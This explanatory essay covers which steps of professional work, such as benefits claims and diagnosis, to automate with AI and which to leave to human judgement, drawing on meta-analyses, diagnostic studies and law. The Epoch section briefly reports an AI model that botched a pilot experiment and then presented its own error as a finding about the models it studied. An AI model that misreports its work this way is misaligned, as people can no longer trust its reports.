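# Designing AI decision support for professionals: which steps to automate and which to leave to human judgement

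## What decision support is and how it differs from automation

Decision support is software that informs or advises a person who makes a decision and is responsible for it. Automation is software that carries out a step without a person deciding it. Hospitals, schools, child-welfare agencies and benefits offices use both, often within a single program, and whoever designs or buys such a program has to choose which parts of a professional's work to automate and which to only support.

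A caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim file containing an application form, six payslips, a doctor's letter and notes from two phone calls. The claim arrived nine days after the deadline. Her office could give her any of three tools. One drafts a one-page summary of the file. Another suggests questions to ask the claimant, such as why the payslips stop in March when the form says the job lasted until May. The third applies the benefit rules, issues the decision and sends the claimant a letter.

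The question tool is clearly decision support, since nothing happens until the caseworker asks, listens and decides. The tool that issues the decision is automation. The summary tool is harder to classify. It automates writing the summary and leaves the decision to the caseworker, but if she is short of time and reads only the summary, a fact missing from it can't affect her decision.

### Structured, semi-structured and unstructured decisions

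Decision support began as a response to disappointment with computers in business. In *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, an MIT working paper, Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) looked back on fifteen years of company computing and judged that very few systems had changed how managers made decisions. Most of the effort had gone into routine data processing. They blamed the lack of a framework for seeing where else computers might be useful, so they built one based on decisions rather than machines.

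They based this on Herbert Simon's work on problem solving, which split a decision into three phases. In the intelligence phase (in the military sense of the word), someone notices that a situation calls for a decision. In the design phase they work out possible courses of action, and in the choice phase they pick one. A decision is structured if people know a procedure for all three phases, semi-structured if they know one for only one or two, and unstructured if they know none.

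Reordering stock is the standard example of a structured decision. The system detects when the number of parts on the shelf falls below a set level, then uses a formula to calculate the size of the order. The formula multiplies twice the yearly demand by the cost of placing an order, divides the result by the cost of holding one part for a year, and takes the square root. A firm that uses 1,200 of a part each year, pays $50 to place each order and pays $3 a year to store each part should order 200 at a time. No one needs to revisit the decision unless demand or costs become hard to predict. Buying another company is at the unstructured extreme, where no phase of the decision has a set procedure. Gorry and Scott Morton thought a computer could only provide data and useful ways of displaying it in such cases.

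The middle kind interested them most, because a person and a machine can take different phases of the same decision. If a problem is hard to spot but easy to fix, a manager can search for it using an interactive display and leave the fixing to the computer. They expected the interactive terminals of the day to have the most potential for these decisions. They called such programs "management decision systems"; "decision support" became the usual term during the 1970s.

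Two of the paper's observations about managers also apply to doctors and caseworkers. One is that how structured a decision is doesn't depend on the seniority of the person making it. An oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is strategic, yet a simulation can largely settle it. Deciding which job goes on which machine in a workshop, however, took human judgement because no good model existed. Similarly, a caseworker may move within ten minutes from adding up payslips, which is structured, to deciding whether she believes a claimant's account of them, which is not.

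The line between structured and unstructured decisions also moves. Reordering stock was once the job of a well-paid middle manager, whose skill affected the firm's profits. By 1971 a formula did better on standard items, on average, than most people. Gorry and Scott Morton added that building a support tool speeds up this shift, because the builder must first study the decision and write down any rules it follows. A tool that a firm introduces to support a judgement may therefore be the first step towards automating it. They did not think this threatened managers, because for every problem solved there would be ten more to work on. They gave no evidence for that beyond the stock example, and it is less reassuring for someone whose whole job is one kind of decision.

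### Four stages at which a machine can act

A second classification describes what the machine does in each decision, which sorting decisions by their structure leaves open. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a system can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

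In the benefits office, the summary tool does much of the gathering, some of the analysis, and none of the choosing or acting. The question tool works almost entirely at the analysis stage, finding the gap in the payslips and leaving the caseworker to fill it. A fourth program might do nothing until she has decided, then fully automate the last stage by printing and posting the letter and starting the payments. The office would learn very little from hearing that any of these systems is "80% automated", because the figure doesn't show which stages are automated.

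The stages may not stay separate once people start working with the system. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how the Dutch student grant system changed over several decades. At first officials knew most of their students, sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. In the mid-1960s the department brought in computers to store student records and print the officials' decisions. This changed how officials gathered information and carried out decisions, but they still made the decisions themselves.

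The computer's role grew over time. To print decisions from a template, the department had to define a fixed set of decision types. It then knew which facts each type required and could standardise how it collected them, so more and more cases fitted a standard method. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a decision and the officer accepted or rejected it. Under a 1986 law, clerks typed in the students' forms, the computer decided and printed the result, and a person assessed the case only if the student objected.

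The arrangement of the early 1980s was nominally decision support, because Dutch officers were still formally responsible for every grant. In practice, as Bovens and Zouridis put it, they merely pressed a button. Decision support requires the person who answers for a decision to also make it, and these officers no longer did.

Human-factors researchers also disagree about what models of this kind can predict. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, agreed with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves a gap between prediction and observation. The four stages are still useful for recording where software acts, but predicting what the person working with it will do requires evidence from real workplaces.

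### Discretion

The grant officers lost discretion, which is the room a professional has, within the rules, to weigh facts and values in the individual case. The best-known account of discretion is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a study of teachers, police officers, social workers, lower-court judges and other public employees who deal with citizens face to face. These workers decide whom to arrest, whom to suspend from school and who gets a suspended sentence. Prison guards, for example, filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", an offence that depends on how the guard interprets an inmate's look.

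Lipsky noticed that detailed rules can give workers more discretion. Most American welfare departments had very long regulations that changed all the time. Nobody could follow more than the basic ones, so workers chose which of the others to invoke.

He gave several reasons why discretion persists. Some situations are too complicated for instructions; a police officer cannot carry a manual for entering a hostile encounter. Others call for a response to the person, because the public wants compassion for special circumstances as well as impartiality. Discretion also helps workers respect themselves and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which is unrelated to the quality of the decisions. The degree of discretion varies, and an officer on traffic duty has little.

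Lipsky observed that reformers tend to reduce discretion and then restore it. Schools adopted programmed learning materials so that teachers could spend more time with some pupils while the rest worked at their own pace. Critics later found that the materials had removed the teacher's feedback and made learning more regimented.

Discretion is not good in itself, though. Lipsky thought that large caseloads push workers into shortcuts, which at worst become favouritism and stereotyping. Decisions about the Dutch grants support his view. Officials gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car decided that he could pay for his own education. A program with no information about how students arrive cannot make that second decision. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in comparable agencies in which the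 legal quality of decisions rose strongly once they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply written rules to a case.

They also argue that some of the discretion had only moved from officials to the designers who turned the Dutch student finance law into a program. These designers had to decide what the law's vague terms meant, and an administrative court rejected their reading of the rules on travel expenses. A designer who misreads a rule affects every student it covers, not just the students on one official's list.

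"Discretion" is still a broad word for a designer to work with. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, divide it into professional expertise, value judgements and heuristic decision-making. The late claim in the benefits office involves all three. Suppose the rules excuse a late claim for "good cause", and the claimant says she was nursing her dying mother.

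The caseworker's expertise is what she knows from training and practice, including tacit knowledge, which she uses but could not fully put into words. With it, she might recognise the doctor's letter as a kind the hospital issues only after admission. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses a few facts and ignores the rest. Hers might be to check first whether the claimant rang the office before the deadline. She makes a value judgement when she decides how much weight to give the claimant's hardship against fairness to people who also had troubles but still claimed on time.

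A designer can write down part of the expertise, or train a model on records that reflect it. If the office later learns how cases turned out, it can test whether the rule of thumb or a statistical model does better. It can't test the value judgement this way, because old files show how earlier caseworkers balanced hardship against equal treatment, but not whether they balanced them well.

Saxena and colleagues observed 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff during eight months of fieldwork at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. One tool in daily use there, CANS, scores the needs and strengths of foster children, and the agency had come to use it for other purposes too, such as calculating payments to foster parents. Of the staff interviewed, 80% said it harmed their professional expertise by leaving less room for value judgements and heuristics. The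 researchers concluded that algorithms should augment discretion rather than replace it. The study provides good evidence of how much discretion the workers felt they had lost, but it covers only one agency and relies on the people whose discretion was at stake. Interviews of this kind also cannot show whether the children fared better or worse.

### Three separate claims

Many people who think about software for professionals make a similar recommendation: automate routine administrative steps, support expert judgement with tools that incorporate expert strategies, and do not try to replicate discretion. This recommendation contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

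The claim about routine steps concerns work where rules determine the correct output, or where someone can easily check the output against the source. It could be true even if every advisory tool were useless, since a program that posts letters would still save time. It could also be false where the other two claims are true. A summary may take as long to check as to write, and the Dutch templates changed the steps that came before them.

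Whether a tool supports judgement depends on people as much as on software. A tool may contain exactly the questions an experienced caseworker would ask, but a new caseworker may still ignore them, or read them out without listening to the answers. Even a tool that helps can raise a problem for the recommendation as a whole. A caseworker might do better with the tool than without it (augmentation), while the tool does better still on its own. The pair would then lack synergy, which means beating both the person alone and the machine alone, and the office would have a reason to ask why it keeps the caseworker in the decision.

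People who say that software should not replicate discretion may mean that it cannot weigh an individual case as well as a professional can. That is a factual claim and may not stay true, just as reordering stock did not remain a job for managers. Or they may mean that a person ought to decide even where software would do it well, because the claimant is owed someone who can hear her and answer to her. Lipsky came close to this in 1980: "We are not prepared as a society to abandon decisions about people" to machines. Proof that a model is more accurate than caseworkers would refute the factual claim but not the moral one. But anyone who relies on the moral claim has to say how many more wrong decisions claimants should accept in order to have a person decide.

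## Comparing the expert, the machine and the two together

Working out how many extra wrong decisions result from keeping a person in charge requires measuring, on the same cases, how often the person is right alone, how often the AI is right alone, and how often the person is right when working with the AI. These measurements also show whether a task needs a support tool at all.

The benefits office could get the three scores from 100 closed files whose correct outcome a panel of senior staff has agreed on. It would randomly split its caseworkers into two groups, one deciding the files unaided and the other using the AI, and then run the AI alone on the same files. Augmentation is the caseworkers' score with the AI minus their score without it. Synergy is their score with the AI minus the higher of the two solo scores. Suppose the caseworkers get 80 files right alone, the AI gets 85 alone,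 and the caseworkers using the AI get 83. Augmentation is then +3 and synergy is −2. A vendor could truthfully advertise the +3, even though the AI alone made two fewer mistakes than the caseworkers using it.

Researchers also call synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, list what the usual definition leaves out. A person and an AI that both judge poorly can achieve complementarity by doing slightly better together, even if their joint judgements are still poor. A team can also improve overall while its errors fall more heavily on one group of claimants. Calculating complementarity requires the right answers, so it describes past cases and can't help a caseworker decide whether to believe the AI about her current case. Because it requires right answers, it also can't be used to test value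 judgements, such as whether to excuse the late claim.

### What the experiments found

Anyone who wants to combine many experiments has to deal with different units, because one researcher counts correct diagnoses and another counts minutes or essay marks. Hedges' g puts them on one scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A small correction allows for the fact that small samples exaggerate the result:

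g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (average with AI − average without AI) / standard deviation

N is the total number of people in the two groups. If 20 caseworkers average 70 correct files without a tool, 20 others average 75 with it, and the standard deviation is 10, dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 0.5, and the correction lowers it to 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But g doesn't show the size of the difference in the original units. In an office where caseworkers vary more and the standard deviation is 20, the same five extra files would give a g of only about 0.25.

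Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 such effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, there was augmentation, as people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people without it. But there was no synergy on average, as people with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.35.

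The same three researchers had found this pattern in 2024, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Most of those experiments used older systems that classified or scored cases. The effect size for people and machines together was 0.64 compared with people alone and −0.23 compared with the better of the person or the machine alone. The two sets of experiments barely overlap, so the pattern has persisted despite the change in technology.

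The synergy figure is much less certain than the augmentation figure. It comes from 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes and 54 of the 451 experiments, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Those who did may have chosen different kinds of task. Results also vary widely, and over 90% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular office. When Vaccaro and colleagues dropped eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20.

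AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, then checked the numbers from 30 papers and found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size. These checks make copying errors unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that the search found every eligible paper.

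The strongest predictor of how much people gained from using AI was whether it did better alone than they did. They gained a lot when it did, but not when they were the stronger performers. The AI did better mainly on tasks that ended in a decision, while the two performed about equally on creative tasks. An office that sees a large gain from a new tool should therefore check how the tool performs alone, because it may be better at the task than its users are.

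Experiments that divided a task between the person and the AI showed more augmentation and more synergy than experiments that did not. This is the closest the meta-analysis comes to supporting the advice to automate some steps and leave others to people, but the evidence is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in another way that mattered more.

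### Who settles the disagreements

A person and an AI working together can easily do worse than the better of the two alone, and a small example shows why. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, the person working alone would be right in 80 and the AI in 85, and both would be wrong in 10. Then only the person is wrong in 10 cases and only the AI is wrong in 5, so they disagree in 15. Both are right in the other 75.

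When the person and the AI agree, neither has a reason to change the answer, so the pair gets those 75 right and repeats the 10 shared errors. The result then depends on the 15 disagreements. Always following the AI settles 10 of them correctly and brings the total to 85. To beat the AI, the person has to settle at least 11 of the 15 correctly, or 73%. Tossing a coin would settle half of them correctly on average and bring the total to 82.5, which is better than the person alone and worse than the AI, as in the meta-analyses.

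The same arithmetic can test whether overrides, the decisions in which a professional departs from the software's advice, improve accuracy. An override adds a correct decision if it fixes an AI error and removes one if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. If a caseworker corrects four of the AI's five errors but also overrules it four times when it was right, the pair scores 85, and her review has not made the decisions more accurate overall.

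How much a person and an AI can gain by working together depends on how often they get the same cases wrong. In the table, the person stays at 80 and the AI at 85, and only the number of cases that both get wrong changes.

| Both wrong | They disagree | AI right when they disagree | Person must settle correctly to beat the AI | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 5 | impossible | 85 |
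| 10 | 15 | 10 | 11 (73%) | 90 |
| 5 | 25 | 15 | 16 (64%) | 95 |
| 0 | 35 | 20 | 21 (60%) | 100 |

In the top row, the person gets every case wrong that the AI gets wrong, so she can never correct it. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 3 cases, and she would need to settle 18 of 29 disagreements correctly. In an office, the errors would probably overlap more than that, because some files are hard for anyone and an AI trained on the caseworkers' past decisions will have learned some of their mistakes.

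Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, generalise the point about overlap. They consider any rule that takes two answers, each with a level of confidence, and returns one answer. They prove, in outline, that such a rule can beat the better partner only if the correlation between the partners' errors is below a threshold. This is because, as errors overlap more, the remaining disagreements are increasingly cases in which both partners are unsure, and comparing their confidence then reveals little about who is right.

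They tested this on about 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. The task was to sort photographs into 16 categories. Pairs below the threshold gained an average of 4.2 percentage points over their better member, while pairs at or above it gained 0.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when one partner's confidence tracked its accuracy much better than the other's did.

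However, an office can't reliably calculate its own threshold with the short formula that Guo and colleagues give, because it holds only when the expert and the machine both do little better than guessing. With accuracies of 80% and 85%, the formula gives a threshold of about 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1. It is safer to count disagreements on a few hundred closed files and check whether the expert or the machine was right.

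The result doesn't cover conversation either, or anything else that brings new information into a case. For example, the tool that suggests questions may lead the caseworker to phone the employer and learn something that was in neither her first answer nor the AI's. She can then correct an error that both had made, so the best possible total in the table doesn't limit a tool of this kind.

A pair that beats the AI may still not be worth its cost, which Ferrario and colleagues say the usual definition also ignores. To find the 15 disagreements, the caseworker has to decide all 100 files herself before she sees the AI's answers. If she then settles 11 correctly, the office has paid for 100 human decisions to get one more file right. Seeing the AI's answers first would save her time, but she might then accept wrong answers that her own check would have caught. This tendency, called automation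 bias, may remove the disagreements on which the gain depends.

### The case for replacement

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl made an early case for letting a machine decide. He collected about twenty studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on questions such as who would succeed in training or return to prison. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the professionals or better.

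In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues reviewed 136 studies from health care and psychology that compared professionals' predictions with mechanical prediction, meaning any fixed procedure that always gives the same output for the same facts. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the professionals were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The advantage held across types of professional and levels of experience. The professionals did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, which counts against the view that meeting the person is what makes human judgement better.

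Many of these formulas did little more than add up a few facts with fixed weights. They could still outperform experts because they applied the same weights every time, whereas people judge the same file differently on different days and seldom learn how their earlier predictions turned out.

Meehl also described the best-known kind of exception. A formula may predict with high confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Defenders of expert judgement often use this example to argue that a professional should always be able to override a model. It supports that conclusion only if professionals can tell real exceptions from imagined ones. In the 100 cases above, a caseworker who sees eleven exceptions where there are five corrects at most five errors and spoils at least six right answers, which makes the decisions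 worse overall.

In Meehl's studies, people usually had to collect the facts that the formula combined. Newer systems do part of that too. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) presents a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO, and *Science* published the study behind it. The system uses several AI agents as a panel of doctors that asks questions, orders tests and debates possible diagnoses. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports the results in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 22% for generalist physicians working from memory and 36% for those using textbooks and internet searches. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

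If emergency departments got the same results, 33 more patients in every 100 would receive the right diagnosis, and Microsoft estimates the cost of testing at a half to a third of the physicians'. The system's lead will probably grow. According to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), much of the system's skill comes from its language models, and it performed best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have already overtaken.

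In the meta-analyses, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, so a hospital can't safely assume that giving the system to its doctors will combine the strengths of both. On tasks where the AI is much more accurate, anyone who wants a professional to make the final decision needs either evidence that her overrides correct more errors than they cause, or a reason other than accuracy.

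### What simulated cases leave out

The Microsoft study's choice of doctors favoured the machine. It compared the system only with general practitioners and general internists, whereas in real hospitals specialists or teams from several departments usually handle cases as hard as those in the journal. The doctors' working conditions also affected the results. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced an earlier version of the system with a score of up to 85%. The doctors compared with that version averaged 20%, but the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Letting doctors look things up in the newer study raised their score from 22% to 36%, still 47 points below the system's.

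The choice of cases is a more serious problem for anyone planning to replace a doctor. The journal publishes cases because they are difficult and instructive, and each has an established diagnosis. A doctor on an ordinary shift sees many people who have nothing serious, and part of her skill is knowing when to stop testing. A system that always looks for a rare disease could do very well on the journal's cases but cause many unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. This objection applies less to the emergency cases, because they came from a database of ordinary visits to an American emergency department.

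In both sets of cases, people had already done much of the information gathering that Parasuraman and colleagues describe. A nurse had noticed that the patient looked grey, or a doctor had pressed on his abdomen and written down where it hurt. The system was choosing among facts that they had thought worth recording. Simulated patients also don't conceal information that real patients might, such as how much they drink.

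The simulation did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment in time. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston have announced a study of real patients in the emergency department and on the wards, which could measure outcomes.

Evidence from outside simulations also supports this result. In April 2026 researchers at Harvard Medical School and the same Boston hospital reported testing an OpenAI model in experiments that included real emergency cases. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors at both diagnosis and decisions about care. In one case it suggested from the medical records that a patient's history of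 lupus might explain their symptoms, which proved correct. However, other doctors had already treated these patients and written the records.

The studies are strong evidence that AI alone now beats generalists at getting from recorded findings to a diagnosis. They don't test the rest of a doctor's job, and the headline figures don't cover doctors working with AI. Microsoft describes MAI-DxO as a tool that helps medical staff through a diagnosis step by step, but the system scored its 83% and 80% working alone, so a hospital that buys it as decision support still doesn't know how well its doctors will do with it.

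### A test on whole tasks

Much professional work, unlike diagnosis, does not produce a short answer that someone can mark right or wrong. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested models on such work by giving them tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the background a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

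*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. An employee would have had to redo every one of these pieces, so Hong, Burnham and Bye don't count the result as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

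Epoch published a second round with newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and were poor at identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem if a system has to decide when to ask for help.

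The test is limited to one small employer, whose staff set the standard for their own jobs. It compares the models with what Epoch expects of employees, not with what employees produce on a first attempt, and it doesn't measure how well the staff do with a model's help. The best score rose by 17 points within about a month, so "none" may not remain true for long.

Epoch's choice of tasks makes the models look less useful than they are. Before the October results came out, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The remaining tasks are the ones that models still fail. Epoch's researchers now partly automate chart-making in their daily work, but they still design the experiments and interpret the results.

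## Sorting the steps of a job into routine and judgement

Epoch's researchers have already sorted part of their job into steps, some for a model and some for themselves. A benefits office has to do the same before it buys software. Its procedure manual is a poor place to start, because software built from it would leave out any work that isn't written down there. For example, the manual might list the step "check that the form is complete", but the clerk who does this may also phone claimants whose handwriting she can't read, work out which surgery "Dr P." belongs to, and accept an unsigned form because the claimant's daughter has explained why he can't hold a pen.

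Someone therefore has to sit with the staff and follow real files from the post room to the archive. For each step they write down what comes in, what goes out, who does the work, and what that person does when a case doesn't fit.

The list should consist of steps rather than tools, because one tool can serve very different steps. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026), which covers American police, public defenders and prisons, makes the point that the same technology can raise different questions depending on who uses it, for what purpose and under how much oversight. Speech-to-text software does little harm when it types up a dictated letter, but in an assessment interview it produces the record that a tribunal may later rely on.

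### Five questions for each step

A step is routine if a rule fixes its output, so that two people who apply the rule correctly to the same facts must get the same result. An office can test this by giving the same ten files to two experienced caseworkers separately. If they reach different results and neither can show the other a mistake, the step involves judgement. Both kinds of step may come from the same regulation. For example, working out a claimant's age on the day she applied is routine, but deciding whether she is "habitually resident" often takes judgement.

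One test for sorting a step is whether someone can quickly check its output against the source. No rule settles every word when typing up a recording, but anyone can play the recording and compare. The time needed for checking depends on the kind of error. Suppose software reduces a 60-page medical file to 12 sentences with page references. Looking up all 12 sentences to see whether they are accurate takes about 12 minutes, but finding out whether the summary omits something important means reading the whole file, which takes an hour.

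A step is routine if the answer to either question is yes. Whether a routine step is safe to automate depends on what happens when the software gets it wrong.

Does the step determine which facts the decider sees, or whether she sees the case at all? A caseworker who has the evidence can correct a bad recommendation, but she can't take account of a letter that never reached her.

When sorting steps, it matters whether an error can be noticed and undone. Someone will notice an error only if they have a reason to look and can see both the output and the source. A claimant whose payment is £20 short can compare her bank statement with her award letter, but nobody makes a similar check for a doctor's letter that software filed under the wrong name. Even when an error is noticed, it may not be possible to undo all of its effects. Back payment, for example, makes up for lost income but doesn't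 reverse an eviction.

The more a step's errors fall on people who can't easily complain, the more evidence an office should require before it automates that step. An office that pays too much loses money and has a reason to find out why, but if it wrongly refuses someone who is too ill to appeal, its accounts show a saving.

Together, the answers determine how far to automate a step. If no rule determines the output and nobody can easily check it, software should at most advise. A routine step is suitable for automation if its errors will be noticed and can be corrected. If a routine step also selects facts or people, the office should split it so that the software may add to the file or move a claim forward, but only a person may remove something or stop the claim.

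### A disability claim from receipt to appeal

Suppose an office pays a weekly benefit to people who can't reliably manage everyday activities such as washing, cooking and getting about. A caseworker awards points for each activity, and a claimant needs 8 points to qualify. One claimant has multiple sclerosis and can cook on some days but not others.

| Step | What decides the verdict | Verdict |
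|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the date of receipt | A rule fixes the date, and a postmark or server log confirms it | Automate |
| 2. Match the claim to existing records | An exact match is cheap to check, but a wrong one puts a stranger's facts in the file | Automate exact matches; a person settles the rest |
| 3. Check that the claim is complete | Anyone can see whether a document is there, but a claim that stalls here never reaches the decider | Software lists gaps and sends reminders; only a person closes a claim |
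| 4. Screen out claims that fail the basic conditions | A rule fixes age but often not residence, and an error ends the claim | Software passes claims; only a person stops them |
| 5. Ask for more evidence | No rule fixes what to ask, and the replies become the file | Software suggests; the caseworker chooses |
| 6. Summarise the medical evidence | Statements are cheap to check and omissions are not | Software gives a guide to the originals; the caseworker reads them |
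| 7. Decide what the claimant can manage | No rule fixes the answer, and no document contains it | The caseworker decides, with advice if it helps |
| 8. Calculate the payment | A rule fixes the amount once the caseworker has set points and dates | Automate |
| 9. Draft the decision letter | An award follows from the record; the reasons for a refusal come from the caseworker | Automate awards; the caseworker supplies the reasons for a refusal |
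| 10. Review an appeal and write the reply | The review exists to find errors in the earlier steps | A different person decides; software assembles the file |

Checking whether a claim is complete can require judgement, even though only recording the date looks more clerical. For example, the form may ask for a consultant's report when the claimant has only a detailed letter from her physiotherapist. Software can detect that the report is missing, but a caseworker might judge the letter good enough. If the software wrongly marks 2% of 10,000 claims as incomplete, and half of those claimants don't reply in time, 100 people will lose their claims and be counted in the office's statistics as having failed to respond.

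Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) describes how Indiana began moving its welfare applications to call centres and a central document system in 2006. The new system treated many missing or misfiled papers as a failure to cooperate. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before. Some of the increase may be due to a recession, which brought in more applicants. Still, the case shows that a paperwork rule can affect many people before anyone considers whether they qualify.

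Screening has the same weakness, and its errors take effect sooner. This claimant spent five months abroad at her sister's house during a relapse, and a program that counts months at a foreign address would reject her. The office can let software clear the claims that meet every condition and send the others to a person. If 12% of 10,000 claims a year fail a condition and each takes five minutes to read, the reading takes 100 hours a year. Most of those claimants will be ineligible, but the reading lets staff find the ones who are eligible. Systems that decide whole cases often work the same way, automating approvals but not refusals.

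The medical summary is hard because the benefit depends on whether the claimant can walk "reliably". A neurologist's letter in the file records that she walks 200 metres unaided. On page 41, an occupational therapist notes that she then has to lie down for the afternoon. A fluent summary could include the distance but leave out the need to lie down, and every sentence in it would still be true. The UK Home Office's tools for summarising asylum interviews raise the same difficulty. A better design lists and links to each passage about walking, and marks where two professionals disagree. The caseworker then reads those pages herself.

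The verdict on step 7 means that it would be hard to tell whether a particular answer was right, not that software would judge the claimant's abilities worse than a caseworker would. A comparison on closed files may still show that the software's advice is useful. The payment calculation also depends on this step. The software should take the start date from the caseworker rather than work it out from the date of receipt, because she may have accepted a good reason for claiming late.

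Drafting a refusal can easily become part of the decision, even though it seems to come afterwards. A caseworker who is leaning towards refusal and asks for a draft will receive well-phrased reasons, including some she hadn't thought of and might not have accepted. To avoid this, she should record her reason for each activity before the software writes anything. The software can then put her reasons in order and add the legal references and the appeal deadline. She can check the letter against her notes in a few minutes.

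An Australian case shows what can go wrong when nobody separates the routine steps from those that need judgement. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then told him it had made no such decision. Two of the three judges agreed with the office, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to release him from the interest. The third thought the law should not let an authority disown its own letter in this way.

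At the appeal stage, the reviewer should work from the original documents, because the summary that the caseworker read leaves out the afternoon.

### Laws that draw the line at discretion

German law sorts decisions mainly by whether a rule fixes the output. Since 2017, section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority issue a decision entirely by machine if a legal provision permits it and, in Lexmea's text of the *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum besteht" (there is neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation). In German law, an authority has discretion when it may choose between several lawful outcomes. It has a margin of appreciation when it makes the final decision on whether a vague legal term fits the facts, as examiners do with a grade.

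Few decisions have met these conditions. In *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated administration, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) give only two practical examples: broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration. An authority that automates a decision requiring discretion acts unlawfully, and the decision may be void.

The legal distinction between decisions with and without discretion also differs from the one a designer needs. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer discuss terms such as "prevailing public interest", which leave the authority no discretion, since a court can review the answer in full, but still require more judgement than a program can supply. "Reliably" in the disability claim could be such a term. Conversely, an authority may formally have discretion while the facts leave only one lawful outcome, and automation may then be permissible.

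Section 35a doesn't govern the disability claim, because German social benefits have their own code. Section 31a of that code, set out in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *SGB X*, allows an authority to fully automate a decision provided there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. The authority must also consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic procedure would miss. This wording is looser than section 35a's because it doesn't mention discretion, and it makes the outcome depend on how the authority notices that a case needs an official.

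German tax law provides three ways for a return to reach an official. A risk-management program flags unusual returns, staff pick others at random, and taxpayers can ask for an official in a special section of the return. The social code doesn't specify a method. A benefits office could cheaply copy the tax form by adding a box for "anything else we should know" and sending every claim with writing in it to a person. The code does limit screening, in that an authority may not refuse to accept an application because it thinks the application is inadmissible or unfounded.

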